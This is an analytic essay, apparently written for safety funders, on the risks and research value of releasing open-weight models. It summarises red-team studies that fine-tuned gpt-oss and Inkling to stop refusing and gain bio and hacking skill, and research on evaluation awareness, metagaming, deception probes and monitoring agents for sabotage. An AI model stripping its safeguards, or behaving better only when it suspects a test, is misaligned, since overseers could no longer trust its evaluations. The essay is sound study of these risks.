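3. Describe the existing defences. Social media companies can remove the images, and a nonprofit coordinates takedowns across platforms.
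4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and then people with no expertise can use that version. Several real cases had already caused clear harm.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is hopeless, but a crackdown on versions made for this purpose is feasible.
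6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. For example, better safeguards on future models won't stop people from misusing the old ones.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. In their other example, using AI to find software vulnerabilities, they thought the added risk was low because attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use them too, and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open models. They assumed that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Kimi K3 has since completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack, so a new assessment might well reach a different result.

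The paper also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found six incomplete. None of the six was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk, but the gaps don't show that the studies were wrong or that the risk was small.

The method covers only known kinds of deliberate misuse. It also has no way to weigh risks against benefits, so Kapoor and colleagues say it can't settle whether to release a model.

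The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used the same idea in its 2024 report to the president, *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report calls the marginal risks and benefits extremely difficult to quantify. NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence, compare it with thresholds of concern, and act if necessary. It also suggested watching closed models for early warning, because open models would probably match them within months or years.

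By January 2025, Bengio and colleagues could report a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness by this marginal standard.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI relied partly on a marginal-risk comparison when it decided to release gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. A normal safety test measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, which is a poor measure of an open model's risk because users can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could.

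OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero and left its other abilities intact. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialised data, including laboratory protocols in which o3 had inserted errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition puzzles that involve breaking into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

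The comparison models were three open ones (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could meaningfully help novices make known biological threats.

| Biology test | What it measures | Modified gpt-oss against open models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Unwritten know-how, multiple choice | About equal to Kimi K2 | One point better |
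| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in lab protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek | Worse |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on making biological threats | No clear difference | Worse |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing experts' own unpublished protocols | Clearly better than all three | Worse |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio | Pathogens, virology, molecular biology | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek | About equal |

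The modified gpt-oss model scored below o3 on every hacking test, and the extra training barely raised its scores. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available from open models, but did not substantially advance them.

The other open models didn't get the same extra training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how far ahead gpt-oss was. That is safer than underestimating its lead, which would understate the risk added by releasing it.

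The researchers may also have underestimated the worst that gpt-oss could do. Their training sets were small, and the tools they gave it were simple. They also didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had removed before pretraining, although a rough check suggests that restoring them would not have helped much. OpenAI's o4-mini had similar general ability to gpt-oss and had seen about twice as much of some kinds of biology data, yet it did no better on the biology tests.

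Every model scored 0% on the simulated networks unless it got hints. That suggests none of them was much of a threat by itself in 2025, but a test that every model fails can't show which is the most dangerous.

METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement before OpenAI released gpt-oss, and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days. It didn't ask METR whether to release the model, or about better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and publishes the result. OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for "High" biological capability but didn't share them, so outsiders can't check how close gpt-oss came to them.

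### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

The American start-up Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small, in 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how the company decided they were safe to publish.

In its own tests, the company first checked what the models knew about weapons and hacking, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. It then tested a wide range of other harmful requests, including some where the model could use tools. Finally, it gave the models harmful prompts and harmless ones that looked similar, as text, images and audio, across 17 languages. The results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

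Four outside organisations also tested the models before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including ones about suicide and child safety. FAR.AI tried to get the models to help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for signs of loss of control, such as scheming and sabotage. According to Thinking Machines, none of them found a capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open models, or, where relevant, meaningfully weaker safeguards.

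Thinking Machines then trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no new uplift on the weapons and hacking tests and remained comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk".

The company's tests of Inkling cover more kinds of harm than the gpt-oss study, but they are harder to check because the company's explanation contains no scores. The modified models had also learned only to stop refusing, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do. If Inkling responds unusually well to that kind of training, the company's tests could easily have missed it.

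Thinking Machines says that matching other models isn't enough, and that it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, could make harmful capabilities easier to use. But its answer is mostly that equally strong or stronger models are already available. That doesn't fully answer the question, because equally strong models can differ in how easily people can adapt them. The company also has a commercial reason to favour customisation, since it sells a fine-tuning service.

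### Small additions can accumulate

Suppose ten open models come out in a year, and each is 5% better at hacking than the best one before it. Every developer can truthfully say that its release added only 5%. But the gains compound, so by the end of the year the best open model is about 63% better at hacking than the best one at the start. After five more releases, it is more than twice as good.

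Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single large step. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes how each model can look safe next to the last one while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope when a developer compares each open release only with its own previous release.

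Releases only increase the best available capability if they beat the best existing model. Ten models that are each slightly worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro don't raise it at all, so the objection doesn't apply to a donor funding a model that is clearly behind.

A donor who paid for one of the ten steps might reasonably reply that the other nine would have happened anyway. At ten steps a year, each step is about five weeks of progress, so open models would reach each later level roughly five weeks sooner. This reply is weaker if other developers treat the donor's model as the new standard for what they may release, because they would then take it as permission to go one step further.

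A 5% gain in ability may also add much more than 5% to the danger. If an attack has 32 steps, like AISI's range, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the attack in about 3% of attempts. If its success rate per step rises by 5%, to 94.5%, it completes the attack in about 16% of attempts. This assumes that the steps are independent and the model can't retry. A developer who saw only the success rate per step would think the two models were nearly the same.

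A donor could solve the accumulation problem by fixing the baseline at one date, so that even in 2028 every new model is compared with the open models of December 2026. But by 2028 almost every new model might fail that test, including some that are weaker than a dozen others, and withholding those would protect nobody. So it makes sense to use both baselines. Comparing a new model with current ones shows what its release would change, and comparing it with those from a fixed date shows whether the overall risk has become high enough that developers or governments should act together.

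European rail regulators use a rule that resembles marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that, under this rule, a new transport system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. But a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas people can go on using all the earlier open models after a new one is released.

### When developers cite each other

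*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) criticises AI companies' safety policies for measuring risk against competitors' models. It draws a comparison with aviation, where a company would struggle to persuade a regulator that it needs fewer safety checks because a competitor has had more crashes. The paper found that, in October 2025, at least six companies had policies that explicitly or implicitly measured risk this way: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

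Williams and colleagues worry about a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. In its policy, OpenAI tries to prevent this by promising to keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. Outsiders would find such promises hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve companies' policies and scored every one below 25% for stating, in terms outsiders can verify, how much risk the company would accept.

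A company can compare its new model more easily with an open model than with a closed one, because it can download the open model and test it but can only guess at the safeguards on a competitor's closed model. Two developers also can't both justify their releases by pointing to the other's already published model, since one of them must have published first.

If developers can justify a release by pointing to models they merely expect, two of them could each publish because the other is about to. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that companies could behave recklessly partly because each assumes that the others will. A donor is especially likely to rely on expected models because it approved the money based on a forecast of which other open models would exist. That forecast could help the donor decide whether to start the project, but the decision to publish should depend on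 which models people can download by then.

The baseline can also change during testing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio finished its analysis for OpenAI, so Wallace and colleagues had no SecureBio results for them. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) calls OpenAI's standard "a moving target" and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without comparable evaluations. In this case, the new releases raised the baseline and made gpt-oss look safer.

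There is also a moral objection. Williams and colleagues describe a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner could say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some countries would hold all of them liable. Similarly, *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI developers should be coordinating so that nobody builds AI with unacceptable risks, and that the idea of marginal risk makes their failure to coordinate seem normal.

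Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does is 99.2%. If one developer stopped, that chance would fall to 96%, so each can claim to add only about three percentage points to the risk.

Marginal risk is still the right measure for a donor who is acting alone and wants to know whether a release would make things worse. It is a bad guide when donors or developers could realistically agree to hold back together. An agreement among safety donors alone would achieve little, because companies publish nearly all the strong open models.

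### Equal scores can hide unequal danger

An attacker can choose a different model for each task, so a new model's average score matters very little. If the best open model scores *c* on a dangerous task and the new one scores *n*, the release raises the best score available to attackers by max(0, *n* − *c*). Suppose the best open models score 80 on hacking and 60 on biology, and a new model scores 70 and 68. The new model looks slightly weaker on average (69 against 70), but it raises the best available biology score by 8 points.

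On most biology tests, gpt-oss was close to other open models, but it was clearly ahead on TroubleshootingBench, even before the extra training. That test uses 52 protocols that experts had carried out themselves and that can't be found online. Many of its questions concern the physical details of laboratory work, which is where novices get stuck. The lead on this test is probably the most worrying result in the study, though gpt-oss still scored below o3, and o3 scored below the expert level. The test was also new and written by OpenAI itself, so the result needed confirmation from someone else.

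Developers can deal with this by comparing models one task at a time, but they then have to rely on individual tests, which are noisy. If each model's score has a margin of error of 4 points, the margin of error on the difference between two scores is about 5.7 points (4 × √2), so two models with identical scores could really be more than 5 points apart. Finding no clear difference doesn't show that there is none. To show that a new model is weaker, a developer would need it to score lower by more than the margin of error on the difference.

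Wallace and colleagues also admit that they considered only test scores, although models also differ in how easy they are to run and fine-tune. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b, so many people who couldn't run Kimi K2 could run gpt-oss-120b. A donor's model could likewise be easier to run than existing models that are equally capable. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, enough chips to run Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $48 an hour, while an equally capable model a tenth of the size would cost about $6.

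The saving matters most to someone who wants to run the model in secret. People who don't need secrecy can buy cheap access to Kimi from other companies, which run it on their own servers and could look for abuse.

A checkpoint from before the safety training would save an attacker little effort, because versions of other models without safeguards are already easy to find. Easier customisation could matter more, since a model that learns biology quickly from new data may become more dangerous than another model with the same score today. Testing this requires fine-tuning both models in the same way and comparing them, which neither OpenAI nor Thinking Machines reported doing.

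Williams and colleagues add that bad actors may not know which existing model is the most dangerous, or may find it awkward to switch, and so use a well-known one. A famous new model could then increase misuse even if a more dangerous one already existed. This probably applies more to careless criminals than to careful ones. They also note that an attacker may get more from two models with different strengths than from either alone. This matters much less if the new model has no particular strengths.

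### Where the argument holds and where it fails

The marginal-risk argument is strongest for a model that scores below the best open models in every dangerous domain, by more than the tests' margin of error, and isn't much cheaper to run for what it can do. Nemotron 3 Ultra's scores on long tasks would probably put it in this group for autonomous hacking, though it would need separate tests in biology. Developers could release many such models without any of them becoming the most dangerous open model. The argument is hard to rebut for deliberate misuse, but the risk of accidents remains.

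The argument that comparable models make a new release safe fails when the new model exceeds them in even one dangerous domain. The donor then has to estimate how much harm the added capability could do, and a percentage increase in risk can be misleading. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. In an invented example, a new model raises the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that would kill ten million people from 0.1% to 0.105%. That 5% increase means 500 more expected deaths a year, while a 5% increase in website vandalism would do little harm.

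Developers could also choose the wrong models for comparison. Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI published guidance for open developers in November. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) recommends the closest scrutiny for releases that exceed the best closed models and only light measures for those well below them. But safeguards and monitoring prevent most attackers from using closed models freely, so a model well below the best closed one could still be the strongest hacking tool that anyone can download. For misuse, the better comparison is with other open models.

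A successful near-frontier run would probably produce a model between these cases, roughly level with the best open ones. Releasing it is unlikely to cause a large jump in misuse, because comparable models are already available, but it could still cause a smaller increase.

### Why it says little about training know-how

All of this concerns what people can do with a finished model. Kapoor and colleagues count a model as open if its weights are public, even if its developer publishes no data or code. OpenAI and Thinking Machines compared their models' abilities with those of other models, but neither study measured whether another developer could learn to train a better one. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch, which excludes the companies and state programmes that would gain most from a full training recipe.

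How much training know-how a release adds depends on which recipes are already public, such as those for Olmo 3 and K2 Horizon. A donor-funded model could be weaker than Kimi on every test and still come with the best public instructions for training a near-frontier model.

Know-how also accumulates across releases. An attacker with a better model can usually ignore a worse one, but a developer can combine lessons from many recipes, including those for weaker models. Arcee, for example, borrowed from Ai2, whose model was far smaller. One useful trick in an otherwise ordinary recipe could therefore help a developer well ahead of the team that published it.

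The six steps could still be used for know-how, with different questions. The threat might be a state programme that has chips but few experienced staff, and the existing defences would include export controls on chips. For evidence of added risk, a donor could give two similar engineering teams the same computing budget and published papers, but give only one the new recipe. The difference in how quickly they trained a good model would measure how much the recipe helped. This would be expensive, though a version with small models would cost far less than the training run itself.

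## What does safety research gain, and how large must the model be?

Safety researchers would also gain less from a new open model because comparable ones exist. Anyone who needs the weights of a strong model can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo. A donor-funded model would add most to studies that also need the training data and checkpoints, but many of those studies may work just as well on a much smaller model.

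### What researchers can do with each kind of access

Many safety studies only require sending a model prompts and reading its answers. Researchers can use a closed model this way to measure how often it refuses harmful requests or to test whether it misbehaves in an invented scenario. The main drawback is that the company controls the model, so outsiders can't repeat an experiment after the company retires the version they used.

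With the weights, researchers can also train the model further. They can read its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and change them to see what happens. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reviewed about 250 AI papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed a model's weights. In 67% of them, researchers fine-tuned the model, and in 27% they examined its internals. In a comparison group of about 135 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing with the models except prompt them.

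Training data and checkpoints let researchers trace where a behaviour came from. They sometimes also let researchers repeat part of the training with different data, as in experiments that remove hazardous biology documents before pretraining. None of the open models that Miller and colleagues covered came with public pretraining data.

### Looking inside DeepSeek-R1

Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, used the weights of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, to study how a reasoning model works. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes two sparse autoencoders that the team trained on R1's activations, one with general reasoning text and one with mathematics. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each activation vector *a* as a sum of features:

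*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *f* is the current strength of that feature. The training keeps most strengths at zero, in the hope that each remaining feature matches something a person can recognise. For example, one of R1's features was active when the model abandoned a line of reasoning and backtracked.

The team then steered R1 by raising the strength of a feature, and watched how the answers changed. Steering normally works from the first word of a model's answer, but with R1 it failed until the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay," and Goodfire guesses that R1 treats this opening as part of the user's prompt.

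When steered strongly, most models become fixated on the feature and then incoherent, but with some features R1 first went back to its original behaviour. For example, moderately increasing a feature for answering quickly shortened R1's thinking, but increasing it further brought the long thinking back. If reasoning models can generally work around such changes, suppressing dishonesty by adjusting their internals will be harder.

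These were early observations, and Goodfire had not yet systematically studied how often the effects occur. R1 was both the first true reasoning model and the largest model that anyone had publicly studied in this way, so we can't tell from the experiment whether its odd behaviour came from its size or its reasoning training. Trying the same steering on a small reasoning model would be an inexpensive test. Goodfire's explanation for the "Okay" effect depends on what was in R1's training data, which DeepSeek has not published.

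### Tracing test awareness through Olmo 3's training

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Earlier work by Goodfire and AISI found that open models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often when their written reasoning mentioned a possible test. Such mentions roughly doubled from Olmo 3 to Olmo 3.1, which differs only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

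Ai2 had published checkpoints from every stage of training, so Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, could look for the cause. They gave each checkpoint the same 444 prompts, mostly harmful requests and attempts to get around safeguards, and collected eight answers to each prompt. Another language model judged whether the reasoning in each answer mentioned a test.

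At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2% of the readable reasoning contained such mentions. They became much more common when Ai2 trained the model on written examples. They fell sharply after preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers, then rose by about half on average during reinforcement learning.

Olmo probably picked up the habit of mentioning tests from DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the examples, and then partly lost it in the next stage of training. Bharadwaj and Kirk checked 6,735 safety prompts and found that 21% of R1's answers mentioned a test. In the next stage, the preferred answers to the same prompts came from a Qwen model, and only 8% of them mentioned one. Someone could check this explanation by deleting the mentions from R1's examples and repeating the training, which is possible only because the data and code are public.

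The rise during reinforcement learning is still unexplained, and Ai2 did not release the attempts the model learned from at that stage. A safety donor could make a training run more useful to researchers by saving and publishing the model's attempts.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar test on Olmo 3, using 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. The table shows how many answers gave at least a weak sign that the model thought it was being tested.

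| Training stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After written examples | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

In both studies, written examples and reinforcement learning increased test awareness in the 32-billion-parameter model. Preference training sharply reduced it in one study but made no clear difference in the other. This may be because one study used mostly harmful requests as prompts and the other used questions about honesty.

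To study the start of this process more closely, other researchers repeated the first 100 steps of training on written examples, using Ai2's own software and keeping the data in the original order. The checkpoints are on Hugging Face as cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT*. Nobody outside Moonshot could repeat Kimi's training in this way.

Bharadwaj and Kirk say it is unclear whether their results would apply to frontier models, because companies train those quite differently. This uncertainty is the best argument for a larger fully open model, although a donor-funded team might not train its model the way Anthropic or OpenAI does either.

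### Which sizes do researchers use?

In a 2025 post on open-weight models and biological weapons, Ryan Greenblatt argued that strong open models help safety research outside the AI companies. A commenter replied that this overestimated the effect of large models. The commenter had looked for safety research using the weights of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and found little. People were instead using an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, or Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter QwQ. On this view, safety researchers would get most of the benefit even if developers stopped publishing their largest models.

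Greenblatt answered that people do use Llama 70B, which could be fairly close to the frontier, and predicted that they would increasingly use somewhat bigger models.

Work from 2026 mostly fits the commenter's description. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) studied deception, flattery and awareness of high stakes in a single 8-billion-parameter model. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) used models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters, and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used models with up to 70 billion. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) studied reasoning training in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, a year after DeepSeek released the full R1.

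However, some researchers have moved to very large models, as Greenblatt expected. Besides Goodfire's work, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) examined the full R1 and found some evidence that it was substantially less safe than V3, the model DeepSeek built it from. People discussing Aranguri's *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* describe how Kimi K2.5 reasons about whether a request is genuine. These examples are too few to show how many researchers have done so.

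Small models are popular partly because they need less computing power. Most of the models in the review by Miller and colleagues had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so they could run on one chip or a small cluster. Heidari and colleagues tested six models but lacked the computing power to steer more than four, none of which had more than 32 billion parameters. Goodfire published a database of examples along with its autoencoders because most independent researchers would find R1 difficult to run. Ai2 says researchers asked it for small open models that they could study on modest hardware.

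At the earlier price of $48 an hour for enough chips to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, 500 hours of experiments would cost $24,000. Many graduate students can't afford that, but a donor could fund a thousand such projects with $24 million. If researchers still preferred small models when someone else paid for the chips, it would be hard to argue that they need another large model.

### Which questions need a stronger model?

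*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a LessWrong report, used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify 477 pieces of safety research from 2019 to 2025 by how much they depended on the most capable models of their time. Only 13 (2.7%) needed a frontier model for their main result. Another 32.9% benefited materially from stronger models, but their main finding or method also held for weaker ones. The remaining 64.4% used weaker models or none.

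Frontier models mattered more in the most cited quarter of papers, where 7.3% needed one and 47.9% benefited from stronger models. The results also varied widely by subject. In interpretability, 86.5% of papers did fine without a frontier model. In research on evaluations, 62.5% of papers benefited from stronger models. Research on controlling and monitoring AI systems had the highest share of papers that needed a frontier model, at 8.9%.

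These labels are rough. The author checked ten by hand and agreed with five, though all the disagreements were by one level and none involved the frontier-dependent category. A bigger problem is that researchers without access to a frontier model choose questions they can answer without one. The published record therefore shows how much they did with weaker models but reveals little about what they gave up. It also leaves out the companies' internal work, which probably depends most on frontier models.

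Research on long agentic tasks has the clearest need for a strong model. To test whether a monitor would catch an AI agent sabotaging a software project, a researcher needs an agent that can do the project and, preferably, hide the sabotage. Nemotron 3 Ultra does so badly at long tasks that it would often fail before it could sabotage anything. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be much more useful, and these experiments seldom need its training data.

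Small models show enough awareness of being tested for studies like those on Olmo 3, but this awareness seems to matter more in stronger models. A speaker in FAR.AI's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* recalls an early case in which a model's outputs mentioned a possible test perhaps 1 or 2% of the time, and says the signs were significantly stronger in OpenAI's o3. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator has already declined to assess whether one frontier model was aligned, because the model's outputs mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

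Models may stop writing such thoughts down where people can read them, so OpenAI recommends studying "metagaming" throughout training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) uses the term for reasoning about the feedback or oversight outside a task, such as who will score it. The recommendation is an argument for having checkpoints from a strong model. People inside OpenAI can already look at the company's checkpoints, and the FAR.AI speaker describes comparing early and late ones in a joint project with OpenAI, but most outside researchers have no such access.

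Researchers can study some kinds of deception in small models by telling or training them to lie. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most open models almost never mentioned being tested in scenarios designed to tempt an AI agent into misbehaving, so it used a model fine-tuned for the purpose. Behaviour that researchers put into a model may be easier to detect than behaviour that develops by itself. Censored chatbots are an intermediate case, because their developers, rather than safety researchers, trained them to withhold facts they know. Scheming that requires long-term planning probably can't be studied properly in a model that is unable to plan.

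### Do findings carry over to larger models?

Heidari and colleagues tested whether six open models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, internally distinguish tests from ordinary use. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a direction, *v*. They then scored each new prompt, with activations *a*, by the projection *a* · *v*, which should be higher for ordinary conversations than for tests.

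At each model's best layer, the internal score ranked a random conversation above a random test question more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the score barely predicted whether the model would mention the test in its answer. The correlation was below 0.19 in all six models, which came from several developers and were of quite different sizes. This suggests that reading a model's answers is a poor way to find out whether it has recognised a test.

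The evidence is less consistent on how awareness changes with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports a power law for models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, so each doubling in size multiplies awareness by about the same factor. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 40 times larger than the largest model in that range, so predicting its awareness from this law would be a big extrapolation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares several measures across more than 30 open models and finds that most are not significantly correlated. One measure could therefore rise smoothly with size while others don't. The only significant link, between awareness and safety, was about equally strong after accounting for model size.

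The best way to apply a method can differ even between small models. In the study of deception probes, a simple classifier separated honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. But it worked best about 31% of the way through the layers of the smaller model and 97% of the way through those of the larger one. Someone who copied the layer setting from one to the other might have concluded that the method didn't work. Bajwa and Poesio found that, even within a single model, the best way to compute a steering direction for deception was not the best for flattery.

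General ability is easier to predict than a single behaviour such as deception, because an average over many tests changes more smoothly. Ai2 fitted a trend to the four smaller Olmicro models and predicted the average score of the largest to within 0.3 points. However, that prediction only extended from 1.4 to 2.7 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is about a thousand times larger than the largest Olmicro model.

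It therefore makes sense to develop methods on small models and then check the important results on a large one. Researchers can do most of those checks with the weights of Kimi or Ergo. They would need a large fully open model only to check findings about how training produced a behaviour, such as whether a stronger model also picks up test awareness from its training examples.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. They also say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that ordinary testing misses. A larger model would let researchers find the limits of these methods sooner, but it would not give them better methods.

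### Does open access help safety more than capabilities?

Some people argue that open models help safety research more than they help anyone build stronger AI. They say capabilities research is mostly about how to train a better model, while safety research is mostly about checking the properties of a model that already exists, so safety researchers benefit more from having a finished model. Far fewer people work on safety, so there should also be more easy discoveries left to make in that field.

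This argument has some support because the leading companies have their own models and checkpoints and gain little from a weaker open model, while outside safety researchers often have no alternative. Greenblatt thinks open weights help safety research somewhat more than other research, but that the benefit would be substantially smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to their closed models.

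The usual reply is that the same access helps everyone. After the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, its users developed better ways to control, fine-tune and merge such models. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", and academics work on much more than safety. Miller and colleagues found fine-tuning in 174 papers, of which 149 involved training a model on new data, typically to improve its knowledge or performance. In one case, researchers at Ohio State University produced a model that beat GPT-4 on many chemistry tasks.

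Checkpoints also help developers improve models. *How2Everything* (2026) used Olmo's checkpoints to track how well a model writes step-by-step instructions. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 scored about 10 at the end of pretraining and 22 after midtraining, so a developer who wants that skill can see which stage to work on. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes a way to estimate test scores from a model's activations during training. A company could use it to spend less on testing, and a safety team could use much the same method to notice a dangerous ability early.

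Safety research can benefit disproportionately from an open model and still account for a small part of the model's use. Suppose 2% of all AI research is about safety, and safety makes up 10% of the studies that use a new open model. Safety's share of those studies is then five times its share of all AI research, but 90% of the studies are about something else. Nobody seems to have measured the real shares for any fully open model, and a count of papers would miss companies that use a model without publishing anything.

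The claim is most convincing for published weights, since safety researchers benefit most from having the access developers already have when they check a finished model. It is weaker for training data and code, from which people can learn how to make a model as well as why it behaves as it does. A safety group could afford to repeat 100 steps of Olmo 3's training. Hardly any could afford to repeat even part of the training of a model near the frontier, while companies and governments with enough chips could use the whole recipe.

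## Do the research gains outweigh the expected harm?

Ryan Greenblatt has made the most explicit public attempt to weigh the harm from open models against the research they allow. He thinks that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would lead to many deaths, but are probably still worth having because they lower the chance of a much larger disaster. His argument is about open models as a group, so it gives weaker support to funding one more, particularly one stronger than those already available.

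### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, considers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make biological weapons. He estimates that publishing the weights of such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if every model that capable were closed and had good safeguards. This average reflects a small chance of a pandemic that would kill millions. In nearly every year, nobody would die this way.

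To support his total, he says that COVID-19 killed around 30 million people and that he thinks open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". Multiplying 0.1% by 30 million gives 30,000 deaths a year, less than a third of his total.

Reaching 100,000 would require an added chance of about 0.33% a year or an average death toll of about 100 million people per pandemic. The higher average is easier to defend because, as Greenblatt points out, pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events cause most of them. If nine in ten of these pandemics killed 30 million people each and the tenth killed 730 million, the average would be 100 million. But most of the expected deaths would then come from pandemics far worse than COVID-19, and he doesn't estimate how likely those are.

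One commenter calculated that epidemics have killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year since 1900, or about 2.36 million people at today's population. Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths would add about 4% to that.

Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, so the yearly damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubts that publishing weights, rather than only selling access, has ordinary benefits worth that much. He would therefore consider releases at this level harmful if open models did nothing to reduce larger risks.

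### What other forecasters expect

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) modelled one route to harm in detail, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He started with the number of people who could make the virus, then estimated how many would try, how many would get past DNA screening and the police, how often the virus would spread, and how many people it would kill.

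He then supposed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack. Without new countermeasures, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 (his 90% range for the higher figure is 1,200 to 305,000). Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the work, and their median estimate was 8,000 expected deaths.

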